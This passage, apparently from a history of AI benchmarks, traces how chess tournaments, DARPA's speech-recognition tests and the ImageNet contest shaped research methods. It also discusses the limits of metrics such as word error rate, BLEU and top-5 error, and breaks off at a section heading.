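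The winners of 1970 to 1972 were selective programs. For 1973, Slate and Atkin wrote a new program, Chess 4.0. In a passage reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* page, they say they had become deeply dissatisfied with the routine that picked plausible moves. After a suggestion from Peter Frey, they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which they admitted looked like the more primitive algorithm.

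Ensmenger writes that programmers almost completely abandoned Type B after Chess 4.0's victory, which he places at the first ACM championship. In fact, selective search had won three years running when its most successful users gave it up, which weakens the case that tournaments drove the change. Those users' reasons came from working on their program, and faster computers had made full-width search practical. The Chessprogramming wiki's page on Shannon also says Type B declined in the 1970s because computers became fast enough, and full-width algorithms efficient enough, for Type A to be stronger.

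Later tournaments gave clearer evidence for deep search. In 1980 Belle, a special-purpose chess machine from Bell Labs, tied with the program Chaos for the world computer championship and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that searching deeper makes up for knowing less about chess. Cray Blitz began as a selective program, but the time it saved often did not justify the risk of discarding a good move. Its programmers switched to searching every move once they had a Cray supercomputer, and they won the 1983 world title. A selective (Type B) program called Awit still tied for second place at the same event.

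Tournament scoring helps to explain why deep search succeeded in chess. A selective program can choose sensibly for 40 moves, then lose the game by discarding the one reply that matters. Sacrifices are especially dangerous to it because they look bad at first. A full search misses nothing within its depth. Tournaments gave no credit for examining fewer positions and did not penalize the use of more powerful computers.

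In 1980 Edward Fredkin, a professor at MIT, added a three-stage prize. Belle's designers received $5,000 in 1983 for reaching a US master's rating, and the team behind Deep Thought, a machine built at Carnegie Mellon University, received $10,000 in 1989 for reaching 2,500, close to grandmaster level. The final prize of $100,000 was for beating the world champion. Marsland compares the scheme with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which Shieber treats as a model of a well-timed contest. Chess suited a staged prize because ratings show partial progress. The money probably mattered less, since Murray Campbell, one of the designers of Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, expected that machine to cost IBM about a million dollars.

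### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of an experiment with search speed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that when he and his colleagues designed Deep Thought, one of his first goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle were a thousand times faster. By the figures in Dr. Dobb's, the nearly four extra plies that speed would allow should have raised a master-level machine's rating by almost 400 points, well into grandmaster territory.

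Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, did most of its computing on 480 custom chess chips. According to Ensmenger, it could process 200 million positions a second and searched an average of six to eight moves deep. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, but he lost the close six-game rematch, resigning the last game after 19 moves. Deep Blue's designers received the Fredkin Prize that summer (Peterson, 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*). The Computer History Museum's essay describes the software as mostly using techniques from 20 years earlier and calls computer chess by this stage "a computer design problem, not an AI problem".

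### Racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended the expensive computer time he was spending on chess by calling the game the *Drosophila* of AI. Geneticists had learned a great deal about heredity from that fruit fly because it was cheap, simple and quick to breed. McCarthy liked the comparison but thought his colleagues had failed to use chess the way geneticists used the fly. In a draft paper, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. He repeated the criticism weeks after Kasparov's defeat in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review for *Science*. He wrote that if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding *Drosophila* for races, there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

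McCarthy thought competition between chess programs had led programmers to drop two abilities and never develop a third. Early programs selected which moves to explore. One early Soviet program skipped moves that resembled ones that had failed in similar positions, unless something had changed. The third ability, which human players have, is to study the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately before combining the results. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play almost as well as before, but existing programs could no longer search deeply.

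He proposed that tournaments severely limit computation, perhaps to one second a move on a single model of personal computer. Entrants would still have played chess and counted wins, but faster hardware would no longer have helped them, so better selection would have mattered more.

Ensmenger argues that the pursuit of tournament victories displaced the study of thought that Newell and Simon had wanted, and that computer chess produced many improvements to one algorithm but little theory. Meanwhile, psychologists were finding that people rely mostly on perception and familiar patterns and rarely look more than a move or two ahead. The programs did not help explain these findings because they played differently.

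This argument is convincing for computer chess itself. In 1958 programmers said they wanted to study thought, but the contests rewarded winning, and by the 1980s the leading machines were built to win. Some work on thought continued outside the tournaments. McCarthy mentions Donald Michie, Ivan Bratko and others who used chess to study intelligence, and Barbara Liskov, who showed that textbook advice on endgames works by comparing two positions to see whether one is an improvement on the other.

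Ensmenger also suggests that deep search came to dominate AI research as a whole, but his evidence for this is thinner. In the 1980s much of the field moved towards expert systems, which depend on stored knowledge and use little search. Chess did not appeal to every funder either. McCarthy recalled telling a DARPA manager in the 1970s that a student's chess program had advanced the recognition of complex patterns. The manager accepted this but asked the student not to acknowledge the agency's support. Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, later attributed the delay to fewer AI researchers working on chess than he had expected. That is a convenient excuse for a failed forecast, but it does not fit the view that chess dominated the field.

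### The bitter lesson and the test of Go

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good outcomes), argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use ever more computing power, such as search or learning, overtakes it. On this view, the chess researchers who wanted programs to play as people do had chosen the wrong approach, and the tournaments revealed that mistake rather than holding back a science.

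Sutton and Ensmenger agree about what happened in chess but disagree about the purpose of the research. Deep Blue was a detour if the purpose was to understand human thought, whereas the human-centred programs were a detour if it was to build capable machines. Sutton's essay takes its examples from contests that methods relying on computing power had already won, so it cannot show how often the same approach fails. Deep Blue is also an awkward example of a general method because, although its search was general, its chips could only play chess. IBM dismantled it soon after the match.

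Go was a better test because full-width search could not handle it. A chess player has about 40 moves to consider, while a Go player has up to 361. Two plies therefore produce about 1,600 positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, and the gap widens with every further ply. It is also hard to write a formula for judging who is ahead in Go. In a 1990 book, Thompson, the co-designer of Belle, hoped that Go would succeed as a *Drosophila* "where chess has failed", and the book's editors expected it to need an approach based more on knowledge. In 2011, Ensmenger reported that the best programs still played like advanced amateurs. Even with vastly faster computers, the method that won at chess had generalized poorly to Go.

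In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning, and combined both with search. Sutton stresses that AlphaGo learned the estimates through self-play, in which a program plays against itself and adjusts to the results. AlphaGo had also trained on human games, but its successor AlphaZero started from the rules alone and used one method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

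This history supports Sutton's reading. Decades of effort to write human knowledge of Go into programs contributed little to the eventual winner, and the method that replaced that effort was far more general than Deep Blue's. But McCarthy was right that Go would require a program to choose which moves to explore. AlphaGo was in effect a Type B program that learned how to make that choice. He was wrong to think that programmers would first have to work out how to make a computer divide the board into parts. Ensmenger's complaint also partly holds, because a program that learns to win at Go by playing millions of games against itself is a poor model of how people think.

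AlphaZero complicates the idea that chess was a dead end. Kasparov took it as a sign that the game could still serve as a "laboratory of cognition", even though humans could no longer compete with the machines. The measure of success, winning games, had not changed since 1970, but it had once favoured full-width search and now favoured learning. Shannon had sketched a program that would adjust its own evaluation formula according to the games it won and lost, but he set the idea aside as impractical. This suggests that, while tournaments set the goal, the computing power available in each period strongly influenced which method reached it first.

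Self-play also depends on the rules settling who has won, a feature that made chess attractive in the first place. A program can play as many practice games as its computers allow and learn from every result without asking a person. Before Deep Blue's victory, Dr. Dobb's had warned that the next challenges, among them speech, language and common-sense reasoning, had no ready-made measure of success, and that researchers would have to devise one as part of the problem.

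## Speech recognition and the common task method

Early speech researchers had no way to settle whose program was better that was comparable to winning or losing a chess game. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, attacked their work in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He wrote that they built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and gained no "simple, clear, sure knowledge". *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes his explanation of how the field raised money: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." Pierce also suspected some researchers of wanting a computer to play Turing's imitation game, and pointed out that a program that understands nothing can fool some people.

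Pierce's scientific argument was that people hear only part of what a speaker says and guess the rest. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), which takes its title from Pierce's letter, recounts his example of a noisy train, where native English speakers can follow a conversation that fluent non-native speakers cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine that could transcribe any speech would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

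Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition and resumed it only some years later, when a researcher arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Koch and Peterson also blame Pierce for most of the shortage of US government money between 1970 and 1986. That is probably too simple, because DARPA started a five-year programme on speech understanding after the letter appeared, and let it lapse in the mid-1970s because the results were disappointing. The programme produced Hearsay-II. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues present it in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* as a way for independent processes to cooperate on a problem. DARPA judged the programme's systems by whether they interpreted a sentence correctly, but scored systems word by word in its next programme.

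### Shared recordings and a partly hidden test

Koch and Peterson trace the new approach to Allen Sears, a DARPA manager who had a small budget in 1985 and had to show what the money achieved. Sears proposed that teams compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard. The most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to explain its methods. This became the common task method, in which competing teams receive the same data and are scored on the same hidden test with the same metric. In practice, funding did not depend on a single round. BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, held a DARPA contract from April 1985 to July 1989, and the first test took place almost two years after the contract began.

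The test material came from Resource Management, a collection of recordings of people reading out questions and commands for a naval database, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN wrote the sentences with advice from navy staff, Texas Instruments recorded them, and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) chose the test recordings.

The teams had not heard the recordings before, but they already had the full list of sentences, all of which BBN had generated from a limited set of patterns. In *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, David Pallett, who ran the tests for the Bureau, acknowledged that some grammars had been fitted to this list, including the test sentences. BBN's final report, *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), adds that a person familiar with the subject would often make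 up sentences that the patterns could not produce.

### Word error rate

To score a transcript, a program lines it up with the reference, which is the list of words the speaker actually read. It then counts the words that the system got wrong (substitutions, $S$), left out (deletions, $D$) and added (insertions, $I$). If the reference has $N$ words, the word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

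Suppose the speaker reads "do not send the ship to the port" and the system prints "do send the ship to a port now". The system has dropped "not", replaced the second "the" with "a" and added "now". That is three errors against eight spoken words, a word error rate of 37.5%. The scoring program aligns the two texts to give the lowest total penalty, so one missing word doesn't make every later word count as wrong. Because insertions count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

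If a speaker says "do not send the ship to the port", a transcript that omits "not" reverses the command, while one that omits the first "the" is only clumsy. Both have a word error rate of 12.5%, because each omits one of the eight words.

DARPA's researchers knew that their scoring counted errors that didn't change a sentence's meaning. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* reports that missing instances of "the" made up a large share of the best systems' errors, and that most of these omissions left the meaning intact. Some researchers wanted to mark such sentences "semantically OK". The scoring software could count these sentences, but only as a supplement to the main result. The software also normally treated "max" for "maximum" as an error.

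One practical advantage of counting words was that anyone with the reference transcript could check the result. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, distinguishes transcription, or turning speech into text without regard to meaning, from understanding, or turning speech into the right answer or action. To score understanding, the teams would first have had to agree on the right response to each sentence. According to the paper, even transcription probably requires some understanding.

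### What happened in 1987 and 1988

In Koch and Peterson's account of the first competitions, a rule-based system from Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) narrowly lost to BBN's statistical system in 1987. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively. They conclude that the metric settled a dispute that had continued through years of argument.

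The participants' papers do not support such a neat comparison, because the two laboratories took different recorded tests in March 1987. BBN had 600 training sentences from each of four people, and its system transcribed 25 new sentences from each of them. CMU's system, ANGEL, transcribed ten sentences from each of ten people who were not in its training data. Each laboratory could use its own scoring software, and CMU reported its results about a month after BBN. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that systems made two to three times as many errors on unfamiliar voices. If BBN's lead was as slight as Koch and Peterson say, ANGEL may have done the harder job nearly as well. Three visitors also read sentences aloud at both laboratories, which allowed a closer comparison, though BBN first adapted its system to their voices.

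The June 1988 test was much fairer. All the teams received the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers, along with standard scoring software and a standard grammar. But by then CMU had its own statistical system, Sphinx, so a statistical victory was not simply a defeat for CMU. The group had already tried Sphinx on 150 sentences from the 1987 tests, according to *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)*, a note from LDC, the archive that now holds the recordings. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy lists both approaches among the group's projects and describes Sphinx as a statistical system that "utilized human knowledge".

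The labels "rule-based" and "statistical" also exaggerate the difference between the systems. BBN's system used a pronunciation dictionary, rules about how sounds change and a grammar. A CMU paper in DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of the March workshop, describes a component with more than 150 pronunciation rules, one of which allowed "Columbia" to have either three or four syllables. The component also ranked candidate words partly by probability. The laboratories differed mainly in how much they relied on handwritten rules and how much they estimated from recordings.

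It is also uncertain who organised the first competition. Koch and Peterson name Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, and the linguist Mark Liberman credits Wayne with restarting the funding in 1986. But the workshop proceedings list Sears as programme manager in March 1987, and he served as a test speaker that September. The workshop papers date from the time, whereas Koch and Peterson relied mainly on interviews. Wayne supported speech and language research for decades afterwards, which may have influenced people's memories.

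### Why statistical systems gained

BBN's system used hidden Markov models. A model of this kind represents a speech sound as a chain of unobserved states, with probabilities for moving from one state to the next and for the acoustic signal that each state produces. Given a signal $X$, the system looks for the sequence of words $W$ that maximizes

$$P(X \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first factor measures how well the words fit the signal, and the second how likely people are to say those words in that order. Suppose "chips" fits the signal better than "ships", with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If the grammar assigns "ships" a probability of 0.01 at that point in a naval question and "chips" 0.0001, "ships" has the higher product, 0.002 compared with 0.00003.

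Shared recordings suited this method. BBN's training procedure needed only a list of the words in each recording, so nobody had to mark the individual sounds by hand. More recordings improved its estimates, whereas a team that relied on rules needed experts to write more rules.

In one experiment, BBN researchers used linguistic rules to give each word about two pronunciations on average, and were surprised to find that the system did better with one. They reasoned that the models had already learned from the recordings how neighbouring sounds affect each other, so the extra pronunciations only made different words harder to tell apart. At BBN's suggestion, CMU removed the alternative pronunciations from Sphinx, and its performance "improved dramatically". This is good evidence that benchmark scores steered research on a small scale, since a laboratory dropped a technique because it reduced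 accuracy.

Grammar, however, helped a great deal. The table gives BBN's word accuracy in early 1987. Perplexity is roughly the average number of words the grammar allows next.

| Speakers | Grammar from the sentence patterns (perplexity 10) | Grammar of permitted word pairs (perplexity 60) | No grammar (perplexity 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four recorded at Texas Instruments | 97.8% | 89.9% | 65% |
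| Two recorded at BBN | 99.8% | 98.2% | 87% |

Pierce was right that recognizing speech depends heavily on knowing what to expect. But on a narrow subject, a system could get much of that knowledge from a list of permitted word pairs, without anything like a native speaker's intelligence.

Faster computers also helped lower error rates. BBN's word error rate with the word-pair grammar was 7.5% in October 1987. In early 1988 its researchers rewrote the system for workstations on which it ran about ten times as fast, which let them use more acoustic measurements and try many more settings. The rate on the June 1988 test was 3.4%. The two tests differed in difficulty, since 40 of the 200 sentences in October were ones BBN's system had got wrong in March.

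The move to statistical methods began before the competitions. BBN was testing hidden Markov models in 1985, and IBM was estimating word probabilities from about 250 million words of text for a separate project on office dictation. DARPA supplied recordings that many teams could use and made the advantage of these methods visible, which probably sped up the change.

### Translation, retrieval and vision

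DARPA and NIST extended the method to other language tasks, including finding relevant documents and extracting facts from messages. According to a history of speech technology by the Saras Institute, the speech tests opened to international teams in 1992. Researchers were soon organising competitions without the government. Koch and Peterson cite as examples MNIST, which Bell Labs researchers made by reworking a NIST collection of handwriting, and contests at academic conferences.

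Machine translation had lost its funding after a committee chaired by Pierce published a critical report in 1966. DARPA returned to it after the success with speech, but translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many good translations. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, a metric that scores output by the sequences of one to four words it shares with a human translation and penalizes output that is too short.

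Suppose the human translation is "the minister resigned on Monday". If a system outputs "the minister resigned on Friday", three of its four pairs of adjacent words match the human translation. If another system outputs "on Monday the minister stepped down", which is correct, only two of its five pairs match. BLEU scores translations on matches like these, so it gives the wrong translation a higher score.

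BLEU put rule-based translation at a disadvantage because a rule-based program might choose equally good words that did not appear in the reference translation. Statistical systems of the 2000s assembled sentences from phrases in human translations, and their developers tuned them to raise BLEU directly. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn compared BLEU scores with human judgements for both kinds of system and found that BLEU greatly underestimated the quality of Systran, a rule-based program. BLEU still worked reasonably well for comparing versions of one statistical system, which is how developers mostly used it.

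### Honest scores and lost aims

BBN's accuracy results are a strong argument for the common task method. With the word-pair grammar, the system got 98.2% of words right for speakers recorded at BBN and 89.9% for those recorded elsewhere. Schwartz and colleagues thought BBN's speakers had probably spoken more carefully. A laboratory that tested only on its own staff could have reported the higher figure in good faith. Shared recordings made such inflated results much less likely.

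In a 2011 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman wrote that the method began as insurance against fraud and became an effective way for researchers to communicate. He suggested that its most important effects may have been letting newcomers in and speeding up the exchange of results. Some groups joined the tests without DARPA funding, which supports his point about newcomers. Liberman and Wayne's later history, as summarized by Interactive AI Magazine, credits the method along with years of steady funding, larger datasets and faster computers. However, the history does not separate the method's contribution from those of the other factors, and Wayne is not a neutral judge because he managed much of the work.

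Critics thought the method sacrificed too much. According to Koch and Peterson, linguists who cared about theory had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", and one speech researcher complained that the tests were "like being in first grade again". *Speech Recognition Technology*, a critique written for a conference session on the subject, argues that small improvements would never reach human performance and that the field needed more basic research. Pierce might have agreed, because he had asked for experiments that produced clear knowledge. A falling error rate shows that a system has improved but doesn't explain how people understand speech.

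The loss was partial. Researchers learned something from BBN's result on pronunciations about how to represent variation in speech, even if it did not explain human hearing. Reddy's 1989 plans for CMU still included dialogue, interruptions and the meaning of a user's request. DARPA also merged its speech programme with its programme on language understanding, and in the early 1990s it tested systems on spoken questions about air travel. Those tests scored the information that a system retrieved as well as the words it transcribed, so a missing "not" could lower its score far more than a missing "the".

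## ImageNet and the recognition of objects in photographs

From 2010 to 2017, the ImageNet contest applied the common task method to naming the objects in ordinary photographs. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin, and networks of the same type won every later contest. Researchers have since examined ImageNet more closely than most benchmarks. They have rebuilt its test set, replaced all its images, and tested the winning designs on photographs of diseased leaves and of the eye.

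### Building the collection

Jia Deng and colleagues introduced ImageNet in 2009. It contains more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The categories came from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and links each concept to a broader one. A husky, for example, is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of carnivore.

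The team collected candidate pictures for each category from image search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to check them. The workers saw a grid of 48 pictures with a definition of the category and selected the ones that showed it. The team asked them to ignore clutter and other objects in the scene but to leave out drawings and paintings. Salaudeen and Hardt report that, in 80 randomly chosen categories, 99.7% of the pictures that passed this check had the right label.

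The contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. Salaudeen and Hardt count 147 dog categories among the 1,000, while the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), counts 120 dog breeds. Very few categories were plants. Since the categories counted about equally, at least 12% of a system's score depended on telling dogs apart.

### Top-5 error and the 2012 result

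Many photographs show more than one thing. The organisers gave the example of a picture containing strawberries and an apple, with "strawberry" as its only label. A system that answered "apple" would be right about the picture but wrong by the label. The organisers therefore let each system name five categories per image and counted an error only if none of them matched. For $n$ images, with $C_i$ the label of image $i$ and $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$ the five guesses, the top-5 error is

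$$e = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \le 5} \mathbf{1}[c_{ij} \neq C_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. One network, shown a photograph of a cat, gave a probability of 71.1% to "tabby cat", 17.3% to "grey fox" and 3.3% to "Siamese cat". If the label had been "Siamese cat", its first guess would have been wrong, but it would have avoided a top-5 error. Later papers often report top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess.

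AlexNet, the 2012 winner, was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns such as edges, then applies further layers of filters to the results. Training adjusts the filters to reduce mistakes on labelled examples. Researchers had used such networks to read handwriting in the 1990s, but AlexNet was much larger, and its designers trained it on graphics processors. The strongest earlier systems used Fisher vectors, which summarise measurements of many small patches of an image.

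AlexNet's top-5 error was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data, and the next best entry's was 26.2%. The 2010 winner had scored 28.2%. Two years of competition had therefore brought the other methods down by two percentage points, and AlexNet went about ten points further. Errors kept falling in later contests:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | System without deep learning | 28.2% |
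| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when there was little error left to remove.

The winning methods changed abruptly and did not change back, which is better evidence that the challenge steered research than a falling error rate alone. *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of such contests, calls the challenge a "catalyst" and a "solid test bed" for the new network designs but concludes that it did not provoke them. That seems right for AlexNet, which combined a known kind of network with faster chips and more data, but it probably understates the contest's influence on later designs, many of which researchers developed specifically for ImageNet.

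### One label for one photograph

The classification contest rewarded systems for giving the name that annotators had attached to a picture from the web, but not for locating objects, counting them or describing what was happening. The organisers ran a separate detection contest in which systems had to locate objects as well as name them.

A web photograph also contains clues besides the object's appearance. Boats usually have water around them, so a network can improve its guesses by recognizing water. Salaudeen and Hardt cite research showing that ImageNet models tend to rely on backgrounds. They also cite ObjectNet, a test set with deliberately varied backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations, on which the top-1 accuracy of standard ImageNet models dropped by 40–45%. The contest did not penalize networks for using the background, because its training and test pictures came from the same source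 and boats appeared with water in both.

### Texture and shape

Networks can also rely on texture instead of recognizing the whole object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used software to repaint one object with the surface of another, then showed the images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. One image had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified it as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three guesses was a cat.

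The experiment used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

To test whether ImageNet itself encouraged this, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. When they trained ResNet-50 from scratch on these images, its preference for shape rose from 22% to 81%, close to people's in many categories. The design could therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet pictures did little to encourage this.

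BagNets are networks that can use only small patches of an image and cannot take account of how distant parts fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet reached 86.4% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, while AlexNet won the 2012 contest with 83.6%. The two figures come from different sets of test images, but a network that could not use the overall shape of most objects would probably have won that contest.

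ImageNet scores were also a poor guide to how useful shape could be. A ResNet-50 trained only on the repainted pictures had a top-1 accuracy of 60.2% on ordinary ImageNet, against 76.1% for the standard version. Yet the two did about equally well when used in a system that located objects in another dataset, scoring 70.6 and 70.7 on the usual measure. A third version, trained on both kinds of picture and then again on ImageNet, beat the standard version by only 0.6 points on ImageNet, with 76.7%, but by 4.4 points at locating objects, with 75.1.

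*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the interpretation of the elephant-skinned cat. The researchers point out that the repainting spread the new texture over the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the image than shape did. The texture also contained some pieces of shape. People answered by clicking icons that showed outlines of the objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

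Burgert's team removed one visual clue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away. It kept 83% when the picture was cut into a 3-by-3 grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, it kept 28%. The 20 human participants kept 76% of their accuracy with the 6-by-6 grid, and a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62%.

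This weakens the claim about texture more than the claim about ImageNet. In both studies the standard network did not need the object's overall shape, but the studies differ on whether it used surface patterns or small parts instead. The BagNet result still shows how well a system could score on the contest's own measure using only small patches, whichever clues ordinary networks used. But results from the modern training procedure suggest that ImageNet did not force networks to depend so heavily on local detail.

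### Judging whether two images look alike

Raising ImageNet scores sometimes weakened a network's ability to judge how different two pictures look to a person, which nobody had trained it to do. Programs that sharpen or generate images need a measure of this difference. Comparing pixels works badly, because shifting a picture slightly changes almost every pixel. In 2018 researchers found that the internal signals of early ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, gave a much better measure, and it became common in image generation.

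*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks that classify ImageNet more accurately also judge the similarity of images more as people do. The test data were small image patches, each with two distorted copies, and people had chosen which copy looked closer to the original. A network's score on each patch was the share of people who agreed with its choice. If four out of five people chose the left copy, a network got 0.8 for choosing the left and 0.2 for choosing the right. On a scale of 0 to 100, an untrained network scored 64.3 and AlexNet 68.9. The highest possible score was 73.9, because people disagree with one another.

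Up to a point, more accurate classifiers also agreed better with people. In a study of 722 networks, agreement was highest among those with only 20–40% ImageNet accuracy on small, 64-by-64-pixel images, and it declined at higher accuracies. ResNet-18, with 52.0% accuracy, had an agreement score of 68.5, while the newer EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3% accuracy, scored 67.2. Stopping the training of a 200-layer ResNet after a few passes through the data raised its score from 67.6 to 69.5 but greatly reduced its accuracy.

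The differences are small, but so is the range, and EfficientNet-B5's advantage over an untrained network was less than two-thirds of AlexNet's. The test used only patches with low-level distortions such as blur and noise, so the result provides little evidence about whether networks and people agree on which objects are alike.

Kumar and colleagues could not find the cause. Training on fewer categories narrowed the gap between shallow and deep networks without closing it, and sensitivity to the distortions didn't explain it either. Researchers usually train on randomly chosen parts of each picture, which in effect gives them more data. When the team used only the centre of each picture in one experiment, all five networks became less accurate on ImageNet, but three of them matched human judgements better. Earlier research had found that the same change makes networks rely more on shape.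 A laboratory that chose its training methods by ImageNet accuracy would have kept training on random parts of each picture.

### New photographs from the same source

The 11–14% drop in accuracy that *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reported on its rebuilt test set came from only one way of choosing the new photographs. Recht and his co-authors took pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that was the source of the original contest images. They showed each picture to at least ten Mechanical Turk workers and recorded the share who selected it as an example of its category. From this pool they built three test sets of 10,000 images, removing wrong labels by hand.

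| How the team chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the selection rates of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, but average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks of the years after AlexNet. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how obvious the test pictures are.

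The ranking was much more stable. For the first of the three sets, the relationship between old and new accuracy was close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A model with 70% accuracy on the original images would get about 57.5% on the new ones, and one with 80% would get 68.6%, so a ten-point lead grows to about eleven. AlexNet also kept its advantage over the older methods. It beat the team's own version of a Fisher-vector system by 21 points on the original images and 20 on the new ones, although that version was considerably weaker than the one in the 2012 contest.

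The team never fully explained the drop. Workers selected the original images 71% of the time, slightly less often than the images in the first new set, so the new set should have been a little easier. The team's best guess is that small differences in how people annotated the pictures made the new set harder.

The result also puts the comparison with people in doubt. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives a trained person's top-5 error as about 5%, which ResNet beat in 2015. The top-5 error of the best model, from 2018, rose from about 4% on the original test set to 10% on the rebuilt one. Recht's team did not test people on the new ImageNet pictures, but in a smaller test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on new images that were difficult for the models as on the original ones.

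### Cameras in the forest and photographs of the eye

Researchers built the tests described so far to study models. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) instead used images that people had collected for a practical purpose. They took 19 models already trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and trained each one further on six new tasks.

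Across all 19 models, accuracy on the new tasks generally rose with accuracy on ImageNet, so the early progress from AlexNet to VGG carried over. This relationship changed among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The slope in the table is the average number of points gained on the task for each extra point on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Task | Slope above 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
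| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal in an automatic wildlife photograph | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Tell whether a skin lesion is malignant | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose a leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Identify land use from a satellite image | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, models that scored ten points higher on ImageNet scored at most half a point higher on the task. Similarity to ImageNet didn't predict which tasks would benefit. Leaf photographs look far more like ImageNet pictures than microscope images do, but the protein task, which uses microscope images, gained most from newer designs.

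A flat line can mean that a task has no room for improvement. That is probably true of EuroSAT, where nearly every model scored above 98.5%. The eye-disease task, which came from a public competition, did have room for improvement, but newer architectures did not produce the gains. The competition's winning team scored 0.936 for agreement with the doctors' grades, where 1 is perfect. When Fang and colleagues used larger images, more data and more varied training pictures, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, reached 0.890. Varying the colours and geometry of the training pictures by itself added about 0.03.

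An earlier study had found consistent gains from better ImageNet models on 12 other datasets. Fang's team noticed that all 12 consisted of pictures from the web. They repeated the test on one of them, CIFAR-10, with their own procedure and again found a strong relationship, so their procedure was probably not the reason for the flat lines. They suspect the source of the images matters, though six datasets are too few to settle it. The choice of metric also mattered on the melanoma task, where the relationship with ImageNet was stronger when they measured plain accuracy instead of the competition's own score.

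### Reconciling the practical tasks with ImageNot

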